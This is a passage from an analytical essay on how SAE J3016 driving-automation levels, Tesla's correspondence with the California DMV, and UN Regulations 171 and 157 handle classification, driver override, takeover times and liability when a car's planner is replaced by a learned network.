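The most disputed of the five changes is the extension to city junctions. The car now handles traffic lights, oncoming vehicles and pedestrians, and the driver may go for days without having to correct it. The manufacturer still tells her to watch, so the feature is Level 2 by design intent.

However, a note to J3016's definition of Level 2 describes such a feature as "capable of only limited" object and event detection and response, meaning there are some events it cannot recognise or respond to. If a learned planner leaves very few such events, one could argue that the feature no longer fits the definition.

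But the note is too vague to support much of an argument. It gives no threshold, so a single event that the system cannot handle would seem to satisfy it, and every existing system probably has at least one. SAE International also states that the listed capabilities are minimums, which suggests that a Level 2 feature may do more than its level requires. The note is therefore better read as an explanation of why a Level 2 driver has to supervise than as a limit on how good the software may be.

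### Tesla's letters to the California DMV

Tesla sold its City Streets feature as part of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) package. The feature's level affected whether Tesla needed a permit in California, which requires permits for autonomous vehicles and does not count Level 2 features as autonomous.

In a letter of 20 November 2020, Tesla listed what the feature was "not capable of recognizing or responding to". According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), the list included static objects and road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, large uncontrolled intersections, bad weather and unmapped roads. The quoted phrase closely resembles J3016's note on Level 2.

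The DMV then asked, in a question reproduced by EV Pulse, which of these limitations would remain in the public version. In a December reply quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, wrote that he did not expect "significant enhancements" in detection and response, or other changes that would make the system responsible for the entire driving task. The final release would therefore still be Level 2. Williams also wrote that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system", according to Carscoops. Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will Always Be a Level 2* quotes him as saying that "true autonomous features", at Level 3 and above, would require further development.

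Williams's answer included both a statement about roles and a forecast about the software's capability. Even if the software improved more than Tesla expected and the forecast proved wrong, the statement about roles would hold for as long as Tesla told drivers to supervise.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was meanwhile talking in public about Level 5, and the California DMV raised this with Tesla in a call on 9 March 2021. Emails released by the California DMV (2021) show that Miguel Acosta, the head of its autonomous vehicles branch, circulated notes of the call and sent a follow-up letter in April. A forum post, *Elon’s tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ*, reproduces the notes, which record that Musk's tweet did not match engineering reality, according to CJ Moore, Tesla's director of Autopilot software. Inquirer's *Tesla tells regulator that self-driving cars may not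 be achieved* quotes another line, in which Tesla indicated that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". The company could not say whether it would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021.

According to the notes, the pilot programme had 824 vehicles, 71 of them with people who were not Tesla employees. Participants had driven just over 153,000 miles, and Tesla was about to expand the programme to roughly 1,600 vehicles.

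The classification depends on what Tesla was trying to build. If City Streets was an unfinished version of a Level 4 or 5 feature, J3016's rule on prototypes would make it Level 4 or 5, and the 71 outsiders would have been acting as test drivers. If Tesla intended it as a finished product for supervising drivers, it was Level 2. The letters support Level 2, while Musk's statements suggest a more ambitious plan. The letters and the statements could both be true if Tesla regarded City Streets as one product and a driverless system as a later one, which is roughly what Williams wrote. But a company that keeps updating the same feature can always describe its plans this way, so design intent is hard to check from outside.

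The DMV accepted the Level 2 classification. Its director, Gordon, wrote in a January 2022 letter that the department had watched several demonstrations and consulted experts at UC Berkeley, according to techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. In a demonstration in November 2020, the department found that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". Gordon added that the DMV would act if the feature's capabilities came to meet California's definition of an autonomous vehicle.

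The DMV therefore had evidence beyond Tesla's word, because the demonstrations could show that the car could not do the whole task. This made Tesla's claim of Level 2 credible. A flawless demonstration would have been much harder to interpret. Gordon's condition also departs from J3016 by referring to what the feature can do. Under that condition, a better planner might eventually bring the car within the permit rules, even if Tesla never changed its instructions.

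Tesla has since replaced its city planner with a neural network, but drivers still had to supervise. The limitations Tesla listed in 2020 describe the older software, so they are poor evidence of what the current version can do.

### The marketing case

The California DMV eventually acted against Tesla, but over its advertising. On 16 December 2025 it announced that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The department adopted an administrative law judge's proposed decision and gave Tesla a chance to fix the problem before any penalty took effect.

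The decision is compatible with Level 2. The names were misleading largely because the driver still had to do what they suggested the car would do. J3016 takes account of the instructions a manufacturer gives to users, but a product name is not an instruction, although some buyers may treat it as one. A manufacturer can therefore assign the correct level, write an accurate manual and still give drivers the wrong idea of their role.

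### The case against design intent

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, and William Widen, a legal scholar, object that this arrangement, by relying on design intent, lets a manufacturer keep the driver responsible for a system that does nearly all the driving.

The objection is mainly about incentives. When a law uses the levels to decide who needs a permit, and the manufacturer assigns the level, the manufacturer has a lot of influence over which rules apply to it. It can advertise how rarely the car needs help and still treat every crash as the driver's failure to supervise. Each improvement in the planner makes the car more attractive to buyers but gives the company no reason to take over the driver's role.

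The Autopian's *Level 3 Autonomy Is Confusing Garbage* argues that Level 2 gives people a job they do badly, and that they do it worse as the system improves. The article quotes a 2020 paper by Missy Cummings that links low workload during supervision to boredom and reduced alertness. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year gets constant reminders to pay attention if a feature needs correcting every ten miles, but only two a year if it needs correcting every 5,000. J3016 assigns the driver the same task in both cases, but the driver is much less likely to be ready in the second.

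For the driver of the updated car, this criticism is stronger than the one about incentives because it applies even if the manufacturer is honest about its intent. A driver may realistically be able to supervise one planner but not another, and the level does not reflect that difference.

The Autopian is even harsher about Level 3, complaining that J3016 does not specify how much time a person has to take over and contains no procedure for when she fails to respond. An anonymous engineer at a large carmaker told the site that "everyone is just guessing". The complaint about time is fair, since J3016 specifies only "sufficient time". The complaint about procedures is less fair, because SAE International does describe a failure mitigation strategy, in which the car comes to a controlled stop in its lane with the hazard lights on, though it treats this as outside the scope of the levels. Since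 J3016 imposes no requirements, it is up to regulators to fill both gaps.

### The defence of design intent

*Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021), in SAE's own magazine Mobility Engineering, describes the classification as "perpetually controversial". Its defenders can reply that the obvious alternative, measuring what the system can do, is not possible. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level.

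A consortium of Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen ran into this difficulty when it tried to develop test methods. It produced preliminary methods for Level 2. Tellis reports in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* that, for Level 3 and above, the consortium found the possible system concepts "virtually unlimited, design specific and beyond project scope".

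A short calculation shows how much driving even a simple test would need. If crashes happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is:

P(no crash) = e^(−rt)

To be 95% confident that the true crash rate is below r, the chance of driving t hours without a crash at rate r must be at most 0.05, which gives t ≥ 3/r. Human drivers in the United States have about one collision in 16,000 hours, so showing a lower rate would take about 48,000 hours without a crash. Tesla's pilot had covered 153,000 miles by March 2021. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, that is 5,100 hours, roughly a ninth of the requirement. The cars also had supervising drivers, so a crash-free record would have reflected the driver and the system together. After a planner is replaced, hours driven with the old one are much weaker evidence of the new system's crash rate.

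Even 48,000 clean hours would establish only an average rate, while Level 4's guarantee of a safe stop also covers rare situations that may never occur during the test.

The other part of the defence is that a driver needs a clear role more than she needs an estimate of the car's skill. Tellis describes a "bright line" between Levels 2 and 3. If debris falls from a lorry onto the road ahead, the driver is responsible for noticing it at Level 2, and the system is responsible at Level 3. If a feature usually noticed debris and its driver usually didn't need to look, it would be unclear which of them was responsible. If levels depended on measured skill, an overnight update could also change the driver's role without her knowledge.

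This is a good argument for keeping the levels tied to roles, but it does not follow that the manufacturer's choice of role should settle everything else. The consortium attached two conditions to Level 2 that J3016 does not contain. The feature's sensing and motion control should be predictable and repeatable, and its design should not encourage the driver to stop watching. The conditions matter for a learned planner because its mistakes may not follow the pattern that a driver learned from the old planner, and because a very smooth system can encourage complacency even without misleading advertising.

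Although finite testing cannot prove that a car can drive itself, it can provide evidence that people fail to supervise it properly. If test drivers regularly miss a new planner's errors, the manufacturer's intention that drivers catch those errors is not a sufficient safeguard, whatever the car's level of automation.

### "Level 2+" and similar labels

Carmakers use their own labels to distinguish a simple Level 2 feature from one that drives through a city. "Level 2+" and "L2++" are common in the industry. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, Chinese companies have also advertised "L2.9 smart driving" and "quasi-autonomous driving".

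A label of 2.9 suggests that the driver has almost nothing left to do, although she still has to supervise all the time. The usage specification would describe what the feature can do without giving that impression. A buyer who reads "Level 2, motorways and city streets, in daylight and light rain" learns where the car can help her and that she is still driving.

City News Service links vague promotion to excessive trust and describes a crash in Jiangxi province in October 2025. A Changan Qiyuan A07 in assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway and hit it, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. That finding is consistent with the worry about labels, but the article gives no evidence that this driver had relied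 on a label.

### Other classifications

One alternative is to name the categories after what the driver must do with her hands and eyes. A feature might be hands-on and eyes-on, hands-off and eyes-on, or eyes-off, with a further category for cars that need no driver. This would distinguish an ordinary lane-centring system from a hands-free one such as General Motors' Super Cruise, although both are Level 2. The updated car's city feature would be labelled eyes-on, as its motorway feature was, so the driver could see from the label that she must keep looking at the road. The manufacturer would still choose the category, so the objection about incentives would remain.

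BASt, the German institute whose 2013 levels SAE largely adopted, now uses three modes to explain automated driving to the public. In assisted mode the driver watches the road throughout, in automated mode she may do other things until the car prompts her to take over, and in autonomous mode everyone on board is a passenger. These correspond roughly to Levels 1 and 2, Level 3, and Levels 4 and 5. The three modes leave no obvious room for a "2.9". But assisted mode covers everything from basic adaptive cruise control to a car that drives across a city, so it conveys even less about the planner than J3016 does.

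China's own classification, set out in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), took effect on 1 March 2022. No 2026 revision was found. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) still refers to the 2021 edition and describes it as broadly parallel to J3016, but its author compiled the guide with the help of language models and does not consider it authoritative. *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (天天值得买, 2026) describes a classification as new, but the details and effective date it gives are those of the 2021 text.

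The Chinese text differs from J3016 in several ways, by that article's account:

- Level 0 is called "emergency assistance" and includes systems that warn the driver or intervene briefly. Emergency braking with a learned model would therefore have a level in China, although replacing the model would not change it.
- Level 2 is called "combined driver assistance" instead of "partial driving automation", which makes it sound less like a car that drives itself.
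- At Levels 0 to 2, the driver and the system share detection and response. J3016's summary table assigns this work to the driver and mentions the system's limited part only in notes.
- At Level 3, the system must act to reduce the risk if the person does not respond to a request. J3016 does not expect a Level 3 feature to perform the fallback automatically.

The article is less reliable on J3016 itself. For example, it says the driver shares detection and response with the system at Level 3, but J3016 assigns all of it to the system.

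None of these differences would move the updated motorway assistant out of Level 2. In 2026, China added mandatory safety standards to the classification. *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) reports that the Level 2 standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. The draft stressed that drivers must remain actively engaged in driving, according to *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (China Daily, 2026).

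A separate standard for Levels 3 and 4 follows on 1 July 2027. 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, reports that these systems must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. The article also quotes Sun Hang, one of the drafters, as saying that a Level 3 car that has to stop by itself should aim to reach the side of the road, out of the way of traffic. A learned planner that drove well but could only stop in its lane might therefore meet J3016's definition of Level 3 and still fall short of the Chinese standard.

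This approach partly answers the objection to design intent. The manufacturer still decides whether the person in the car is a driver or a fallback-ready user, but either choice brings binding requirements, so a company cannot escape safety regulation by keeping its city feature at Level 2. The company can still leave the driver to supervise a car that almost never needs her to intervene.

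## Who can override the system, and can they do it in time?

The driver of the updated car can take over from the motorway feature at any moment by steering, braking or switching it off, and the new planner does not change that. But to take over in time, she first has to notice that the planner has made a mistake, possibly without an alert.

At Level 3, UN rules govern how long the car must keep driving after it asks the user to take over. A Level 4 feature may delay giving control to a person who wants to drive.

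### When the system has to let go

SAE International expects a feature at Levels 1 to 3 to disengage immediately when the driver or fallback-ready user requests it, but at Levels 4 and 5 the system may delay disengaging.

The difference comes from who performs the fallback. At Levels 1 and 2 the person is driving the whole time, so a feature that kept control of the steering would stop her from driving. At Level 3, the fallback-ready user must be able to take over even if the system has detected nothing wrong. SAE International gives the example of a broken suspension component, which the system may not monitor but the user can feel in the car's handling. At Levels 4 and 5 the system performs the fallback without relying on a person, and a sudden handover can be more dangerous than a short delay.

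J3016 contains two examples of such a wait. In a tight curve, a Level 4 motorway driving system may hand over control gradually, as the user's steering shows that she is fully engaged again. In a high-speed convoy with small gaps, the system may move the car out of the convoy before handing over control, because people may not be able to drive safely that close together.

Some Level 4 and 5 vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals that passengers can use. They may still be able to demand a stop, for example by pulling an emergency lever, and the system then drives the vehicle to the shoulder or stops it in its path. SAE International allows manufacturers to prevent people from performing the fallback if that reduces the risk of a crash.

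None of this affects the updated car while it remains at Level 2. But suppose the manufacturer later sells a Level 4 version with a learned planner. Engineers could write an explicit rule for the delay, such as keeping the system in control until sideways acceleration drops below a set value. If they left the timing to the network instead, nobody could predict how long a passenger would have to wait, and J3016 gives no maximum.

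### Help from outside the car

In Wendling's example of the double-parked car, the operations centre could either send the driverless vehicle instructions, which J3016 calls remote assistance, or steer it by joystick, which J3016 calls remote driving. In one of SAE International's examples of remote assistance, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. An assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

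A remote driver has the authority to overrule the system, and SAE International does not count remote driving as driving automation at all.

A remote assistant has much less power to override than a remote driver. She can give the car a new path or goal, but she cannot correct a bad steering movement while it is happening. A new planner may also respond differently to the same instruction. The old one might have driven over a bag in the road at walking pace, while the new one might steer around it into the next lane. Unless the assistant's screen shows the planned path, she approves a manoeuvre without knowing what it will be.

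A remote driver can intervene directly in the car's movement, but she depends on the wireless link. If half a second passes between the camera image and the brakes' response, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time.

### The treaty and the German law

Any legally enforceable right to override has to come from outside J3016. In much of the world the starting point is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty that the United States has not joined. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times.

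Under Article 8(5bis), in force since 2016, an assistance system conforms to this rule if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles. A system that does not meet them still conforms if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore does not require that drivers be able to override every system.

Article 34bis followed in 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with a country's technical rules and its laws on operation. This applies only within that country, so a state can permit cars without a human driver but cannot oblige its neighbours to accept them.

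German law is stricter for cars that still have a driver. Since 2017, section 1a of the Road Traffic Act has required that the driver be able to manually override or deactivate a highly or fully automated driving function at any time. Section 1b lets her turn away from the traffic, but she must remain ready to take over. She must take over without delay when the system prompts her, and also when she should recognize from obvious circumstances that the conditions for using it no longer exist. That second duty resembles J3016's receptivity.

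A 2021 amendment created the role of technical supervisor for driverless vehicles, a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes. In J3016's terms, this role is close to remote assistance, with the added ability to deactivate the vehicle.

### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

The updated car's motorway feature is a driver control assistance system under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), one of the international vehicle regulations that the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers. UNECE equates these systems with SAE Level 2 and describes the regulation as technologically neutral, so the duties below apply whether the system uses written rules or a neural network. The details come from the original text, in force since September 2024, which later amendments have changed in places.

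The driver must be able to override or deactivate the system safely at any time. Each control works a little differently:

- Steering overrides the system's steering, and the effort needed may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the force it takes to hold up 5 kg.
- Braking harder than the system overrides its control of speed, and the system may not resume until the driver takes a separate action.
- Accelerating harder than the system also overrides its control of speed, but the system resumes afterwards.

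A driver can override the feature without switching it off. She can steer around a pothole, for example, and let the feature carry on, provided her input has priority while she gives it.

UNECE also requires the system to monitor the driver's hands and eyes to check whether she is paying attention. Above 10 km/h, it must prompt her to put her hands on the wheel once they have been off it for five seconds, though it may wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that she is not looking away.

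The rules on where the driver looks are stricter. After she has looked away for five seconds, the system asks her to look back at the road, and no more than three seconds later it repeats the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration. If she still does not respond, the system must, within another five seconds, tell her to take over the steering. It starts to bring the car to a safe stop no later than ten seconds after the first stronger request. Looking at the dashboard does not count as attention to the road, and the manufacturer must have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing up briefly just so the camera registers them as attentive.

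These are maximum times, and a manufacturer may set shorter ones. But at 130 km/h, a driver who looks away from the road could travel 650 m before the stop begins.

The rules on when drivers must keep their hands on the wheel are changing. The original text mentioned manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, but left the specific requirements blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a 2025 supplement removed those mentions to avoid misinterpretation, because the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving such manoeuvres. In January 2026 a UNECE working party adopted a draft that does allow them. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the draft would let the car overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere.

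Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but had reservations about the other extensions, which he thought might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. The working party still sent the draft to the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations. Another proposal, dated to April by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let systems omit the hands-on request at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

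When a car's planner has just changed, it matters a good deal whether the driver has her hands on the wheel. If she does, she can feel an unexpected steering movement as it begins. Otherwise, she has to see it, understand it and reach for the wheel.

### Level 3 under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers lane-keeping systems that let the driver stop watching the road. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes them as performing the driving task in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which the January 2023 version raised to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a broader regulation on automated driving systems,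 UN Regulation No. 185, dates from June 2026.

When a Level 3 system reaches its limits, it issues what the regulation calls a transition demand, equivalent to J3016's request to intervene. The system must use a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and escalate the demand within four seconds. It must also switch off films or games on the car's own displays. It keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

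During this manoeuvre the system aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the stop takes:

time = v / a = 36.1 / 4 = 9 s

distance = v² / (2a) = 36.1² / 8 = 163 m

The next table compares the two UN regulations for a car travelling at a constant 130 km/h until the final braking. For Level 2, timing starts when the driver looks away from the road, and for Level 3, it starts with the transition demand.

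| Event | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2: first request to look back | 5 s at the latest | 181 m |
| Level 2: stronger request | 8 s at the latest | 289 m |
| Level 2: instruction to take over the steering | 13 s at the latest | 469 m |
| Level 2: safe stop begins | 18 s at the latest | 650 m |
| Level 3: demand escalates | 4 s at the latest | 144 m |
| Level 3: minimum risk manoeuvre begins | 10 s at the earliest | 361 m |
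| Level 3: standstill, braking at 4 m/s² | 19 s | 524 m |

The Level 2 times concern the driver's inattention and are unrelated to planner errors, which may happen in the first second.

For an event the system knows about beforehand, such as the end of the motorway, the United Nations regulation requires a demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 m ahead. For an event nobody could foresee, such as a load falling from a lorry, the system issues the demand when it detects the event. The load may be much closer than 524 m by then, so the system itself has to avoid it.

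A Level 3 system must also check that the driver is available to take over. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, it starts a transition demand. It must also treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It then warns her for up to 15 seconds before starting the demand. Suppose she falls asleep just after showing two such signs. If the system uses the full 30 and 15 seconds and starts the manoeuvre ten seconds into the demand, the car stops 64 seconds after she fell asleep, having travelled more than 2 km. The system is driving throughout, so this is safe as long as it can handle that distance.

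### The limits on overriding a Level 3 system

The introduction to Regulation 157 says the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules limit this. The system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it would create an imminent risk of collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay deactivation until the danger has passed. J3016 calls for immediate disengagement at Level 3, so the binding rules give the system some of the discretion that SAE International reserves for Levels 4 and 5.

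The system can have good reason to suppress the driver's steering. Someone who looks up from a book and sees a lorry may swerve into a car beside her that the system has already detected. But this justification depends on the system judging the risk correctly. If it wrongly detects a vehicle in the next lane, it may resist a driver who is steering there for good reason. A manufacturer that replaces the planner therefore also has to check whether the new software changes when the system suppresses the driver's steering.

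The United Nations regulation lets the manufacturer decide how much force a driver must apply to the steering wheel, and for how long, to override the system. The manufacturer must specify both values and justify them to the testing body. The threshold depends partly on whether the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. If the driver brakes harder than the system, she overrides its control of speed, but the system stays active unless she is also holding the wheel. Without this rule, braking could leave a moving car with nobody steering it.

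When the driver takes over, the system may not drop automatically into a Level 2 mode. She gets the whole driving task back, perhaps with some steering support that fades out. This prevents her from believing that the car is still steering when it no longer is, or the reverse.

### How long people take

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the hardest cases to human operators. The operators also have less practice at handling these cases, because the machine does the routine work they would have learned from. According to earlier vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it.

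She reasoned about factories and control rooms and gave no figure for cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to intervene after a request or critical event. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 97 m in that time. It covers 361 m in the ten seconds of Regulation 157, so the average driver seems to have ample time.

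Mean takeover times varied widely between experimental conditions, however, from under one second to almost 20. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower when they had been doing a visual task or holding a device. The requirement for a sound or vibration fits these results well, but the rule about displays fits them less well because it switches off only the car's own screen, and the driver may still be holding a phone.

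Intervening is also only the start of a takeover, because a person can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. *Transition to manual* (2014), a simulator experiment by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. A car at 130 km/h travels more than 1.2 km in 35 seconds. The drivers were less steady during that time, though not necessarily dangerous.

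J3016 doesn't specify how long "sufficient time" is, so it gives little help in judging such results. In *SAE J3016 Fifty shades of gray from L2 to L3*, a discussion among S&P Global analysts, MacRae and Khan (2023) add that the standard also has no measurable definition of a successful handover. Their colleague Jeremy Carlson suggests, based on human factors research, that no reasonable interval exists, and offers this as the main reason carmakers prefer advanced Level 2 features to Level 3. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that ten seconds is enough for most people to start driving, but some will need longer. A Level 3 car therefore has to be able to stop without their help.

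### Noticing an error without a warning

At Level 2, the takeover time starts from a different point because the feature may not detect its own mistakes. The driver has to see what the car is doing, realise that it is wrong and then act.

A planner might begin to steer towards the next lane by mistake, with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². That is gentle, since UNECE allows up to 1.5 m/s² in an intended lane change, on top of the acceleration from the road's curvature. A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a lane 3.6 m wide, has 0.85 m to spare on each side. The sideways distance in metres after t seconds is ½ × 1 × t², so the car reaches the line after 1.3 seconds and has moved a full lane after 2.7 seconds.

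When the system makes a mistaken steering movement, a driver with her hands on the wheel who reacts within a second can hold the car in its lane, but one who needs the average takeover time will be in the next lane before she starts to correct it. UNECE requires that the system's actions remain controllable, taking into account how long the driver may need to react, and suggests limiting the steering output as one way to do this. Such a limit can be implemented outside the planner, so it can stay in place when the planner changes. It slows a mistaken movement but does not help the driver recognise the mistake.

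Recognizing the need to intervene is hard even for people who are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise highly reliable automation on a test track until the car failed to respond to an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders kept the participants' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle, including people who had been explicitly told about the system's limits. They apparently expected the car to avoid it.

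This experiment is the best evidence for a complaint by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety. ETSC argues that eye-tracking cannot detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to its own regulation that driver monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A camera can detect that a driver is reading her messages, but not that she has seen an obstacle and is trusting the car to stop.

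A steering-wheel sensor shows even less about whether the driver is paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. The drivers received 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. They usually responded by quickly nudging the wheel, which satisfied the sensor whether or not they were watching the road.

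### The Autopilot investigation

The largest collection of real crashes with a supervised system comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside, and closed the case in April 2024. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes and excluded about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault, which left 467.

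In 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. A car at 130 km/h travels 181 m in five seconds. Most drivers in the crashes NHTSA analysed braked or steered very late or not at all.

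Another 111 cars left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Regulators want thresholds against unintended inputs because a driver may switch off the steering with a light touch and not notice. But if the system requires a strong pull, the driver may lose time when she needs to intervene.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely, and that this mismatch led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added stronger alerts through a software update. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued.

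The figures cover only crashes, so they leave out the times a driver corrected the car in time. They also do not show whether Autopilot users crashed more often than other drivers. They do show that several seconds and a working brake pedal are often not enough to prevent a crash.

### What a learned planner adds

All of this evidence comes from older systems or from automation simulated for an experiment. The people in the test-track study were not supervising a modern end-to-end network, and most of the crashes in the Autopilot case predate Tesla's change to one. Applying the results to the updated car requires an inference that is stronger for some effects than for others.

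The strongest evidence is for the decline in attention that The Autopian described, in which people become worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. Bainbridge's argument and the test-track experiment both support this, and neither depends on how engineers built the automation. UNECE assumes it in the introduction to Regulation 171: "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust the system".

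Smoother driving may have a similar effect, though there is less evidence for this. A planner that has learned from human drivers may brake and change lanes much as a person would, and passengers tend to take smooth driving as a sign of competence. Jerky driving at least makes the driver regularly aware that the planner has limits. An experiment would need to vary smoothness and error rate separately to measure how much each contributes to trust.

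An update can change which errors the driver needs to watch for. Suppose she has spent months learning that the old planner braked late for merging lorries, and so covers the brake pedal near slip roads. The new planner may handle lorries well but misjudge stationary cars. Look's simulations make such a shift plausible, but they included no human supervisor, so they cannot show whether a driver would have caught either kind of error. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to describe a system's capabilities and limits to drivers, but UNECE concedes that it cannot guarantee that anyone will read or understand the description.

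Complaints are the closest thing to field evidence on learned planners. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which by then used a learned planner, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as driving through red lights. It did so partly to determine whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. Such reports can reveal a type of error, but not how often it happens or how often supervising drivers prevent it.

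At Level 3, the ten seconds under Regulation 157 begin when the system detects that it needs the user to take over. An engineer can list the conditions under which a rule-based planner cannot continue, such as missing lane markings. In a situation unlike its training data, a learned planner may produce a smooth but wrong path without any sign of a problem. If no other part of the system detects the error, there is no transition demand, and the fallback-ready user, who is allowed to be reading, has no reason to look up. Her right to take over immediately is then of little use, and safety depends on the system's other checks.

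### Can fewer errors make up for poorer supervision?

The opposing case is simple and fairly strong. What matters to people on the road is the number of crashes, and a planner that rarely errs may cause fewer of them even if its driver has become a poor supervisor. As a rough model:

crashes per km = errors per km × share of errors that the driver misses

Suppose the old planner makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km and the driver, who is alert, misses 1% of them, which gives one crash every 100,000 km. The new planner makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km, but the driver is more relaxed and misses 5% of them, which gives one crash every 200,000 km. The update has halved the crash rate even though the driver now misses a five times larger share of the errors.

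The new planner makes a tenth as many errors, so the car is safer with it as long as the driver misses fewer than 10% of them. If she missed 28%, the share of participants who crashed on the test track, the car would crash about every 36,000 km, almost three times as often as before the update. The 28% figure comes from a single staged obstacle and may not be typical of real errors, but it is high enough that a manufacturer cannot assume a better planner will make the car safer.

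The model also leaves out some things that favour the learned planner. A missed error does not always cause a crash, because other road users react and UNECE requires cars with these systems to have automatic emergency braking. Fewer errors are a clear gain where people had little chance of intervening, as with a sudden swerve at motorway speed. A learned planner that handles more situations by itself could therefore prevent crashes that human supervision would not have.

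Other omitted factors favour the old planner. Its errors may have been frequent but mild and easy to foresee, whereas the new one's may be sudden and leave the driver less time to react. The share of errors she misses will probably also change over time. It may be high in the days after the update, when she still expects the old mistakes, then fall as she learns the new ones, and rise again after months without any. A manufacturer that tests the new planner with trained staff for a few weeks would observe only the early part of this pattern, and only in drivers whose job is to pay attention.

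## Who answers in law when the planner errs?

J3016 leaves liability to the law, so who is legally responsible for a planner's mistake depends on the country or, in the United States, the state.

Suppose the learned planner takes the updated car through a red light and hits a cyclist. Four legal questions follow, and a different person or company may be answerable for each:

1. Traffic offence: who broke the rule about red lights? The usual penalty is a fine or points on a driving licence.
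2. Crime: if the cyclist dies, did somebody commit an offence such as negligent homicide? Prosecutors have to prove that person's fault.
3. Compensation from the driver or owner: who pays for the cyclist's treatment and lost income? Some countries require proof of fault, while others make the owner liable without it.
4. Product liability: does the manufacturer have to pay because the car was defective?

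A driver may avoid a criminal conviction and still owe damages, and a manufacturer may owe damages for a crash even if the police fined only the driver. S&P Global's view that liability moves to the manufacturer at Level 3 is therefore too simple.

### One red light in five legal systems

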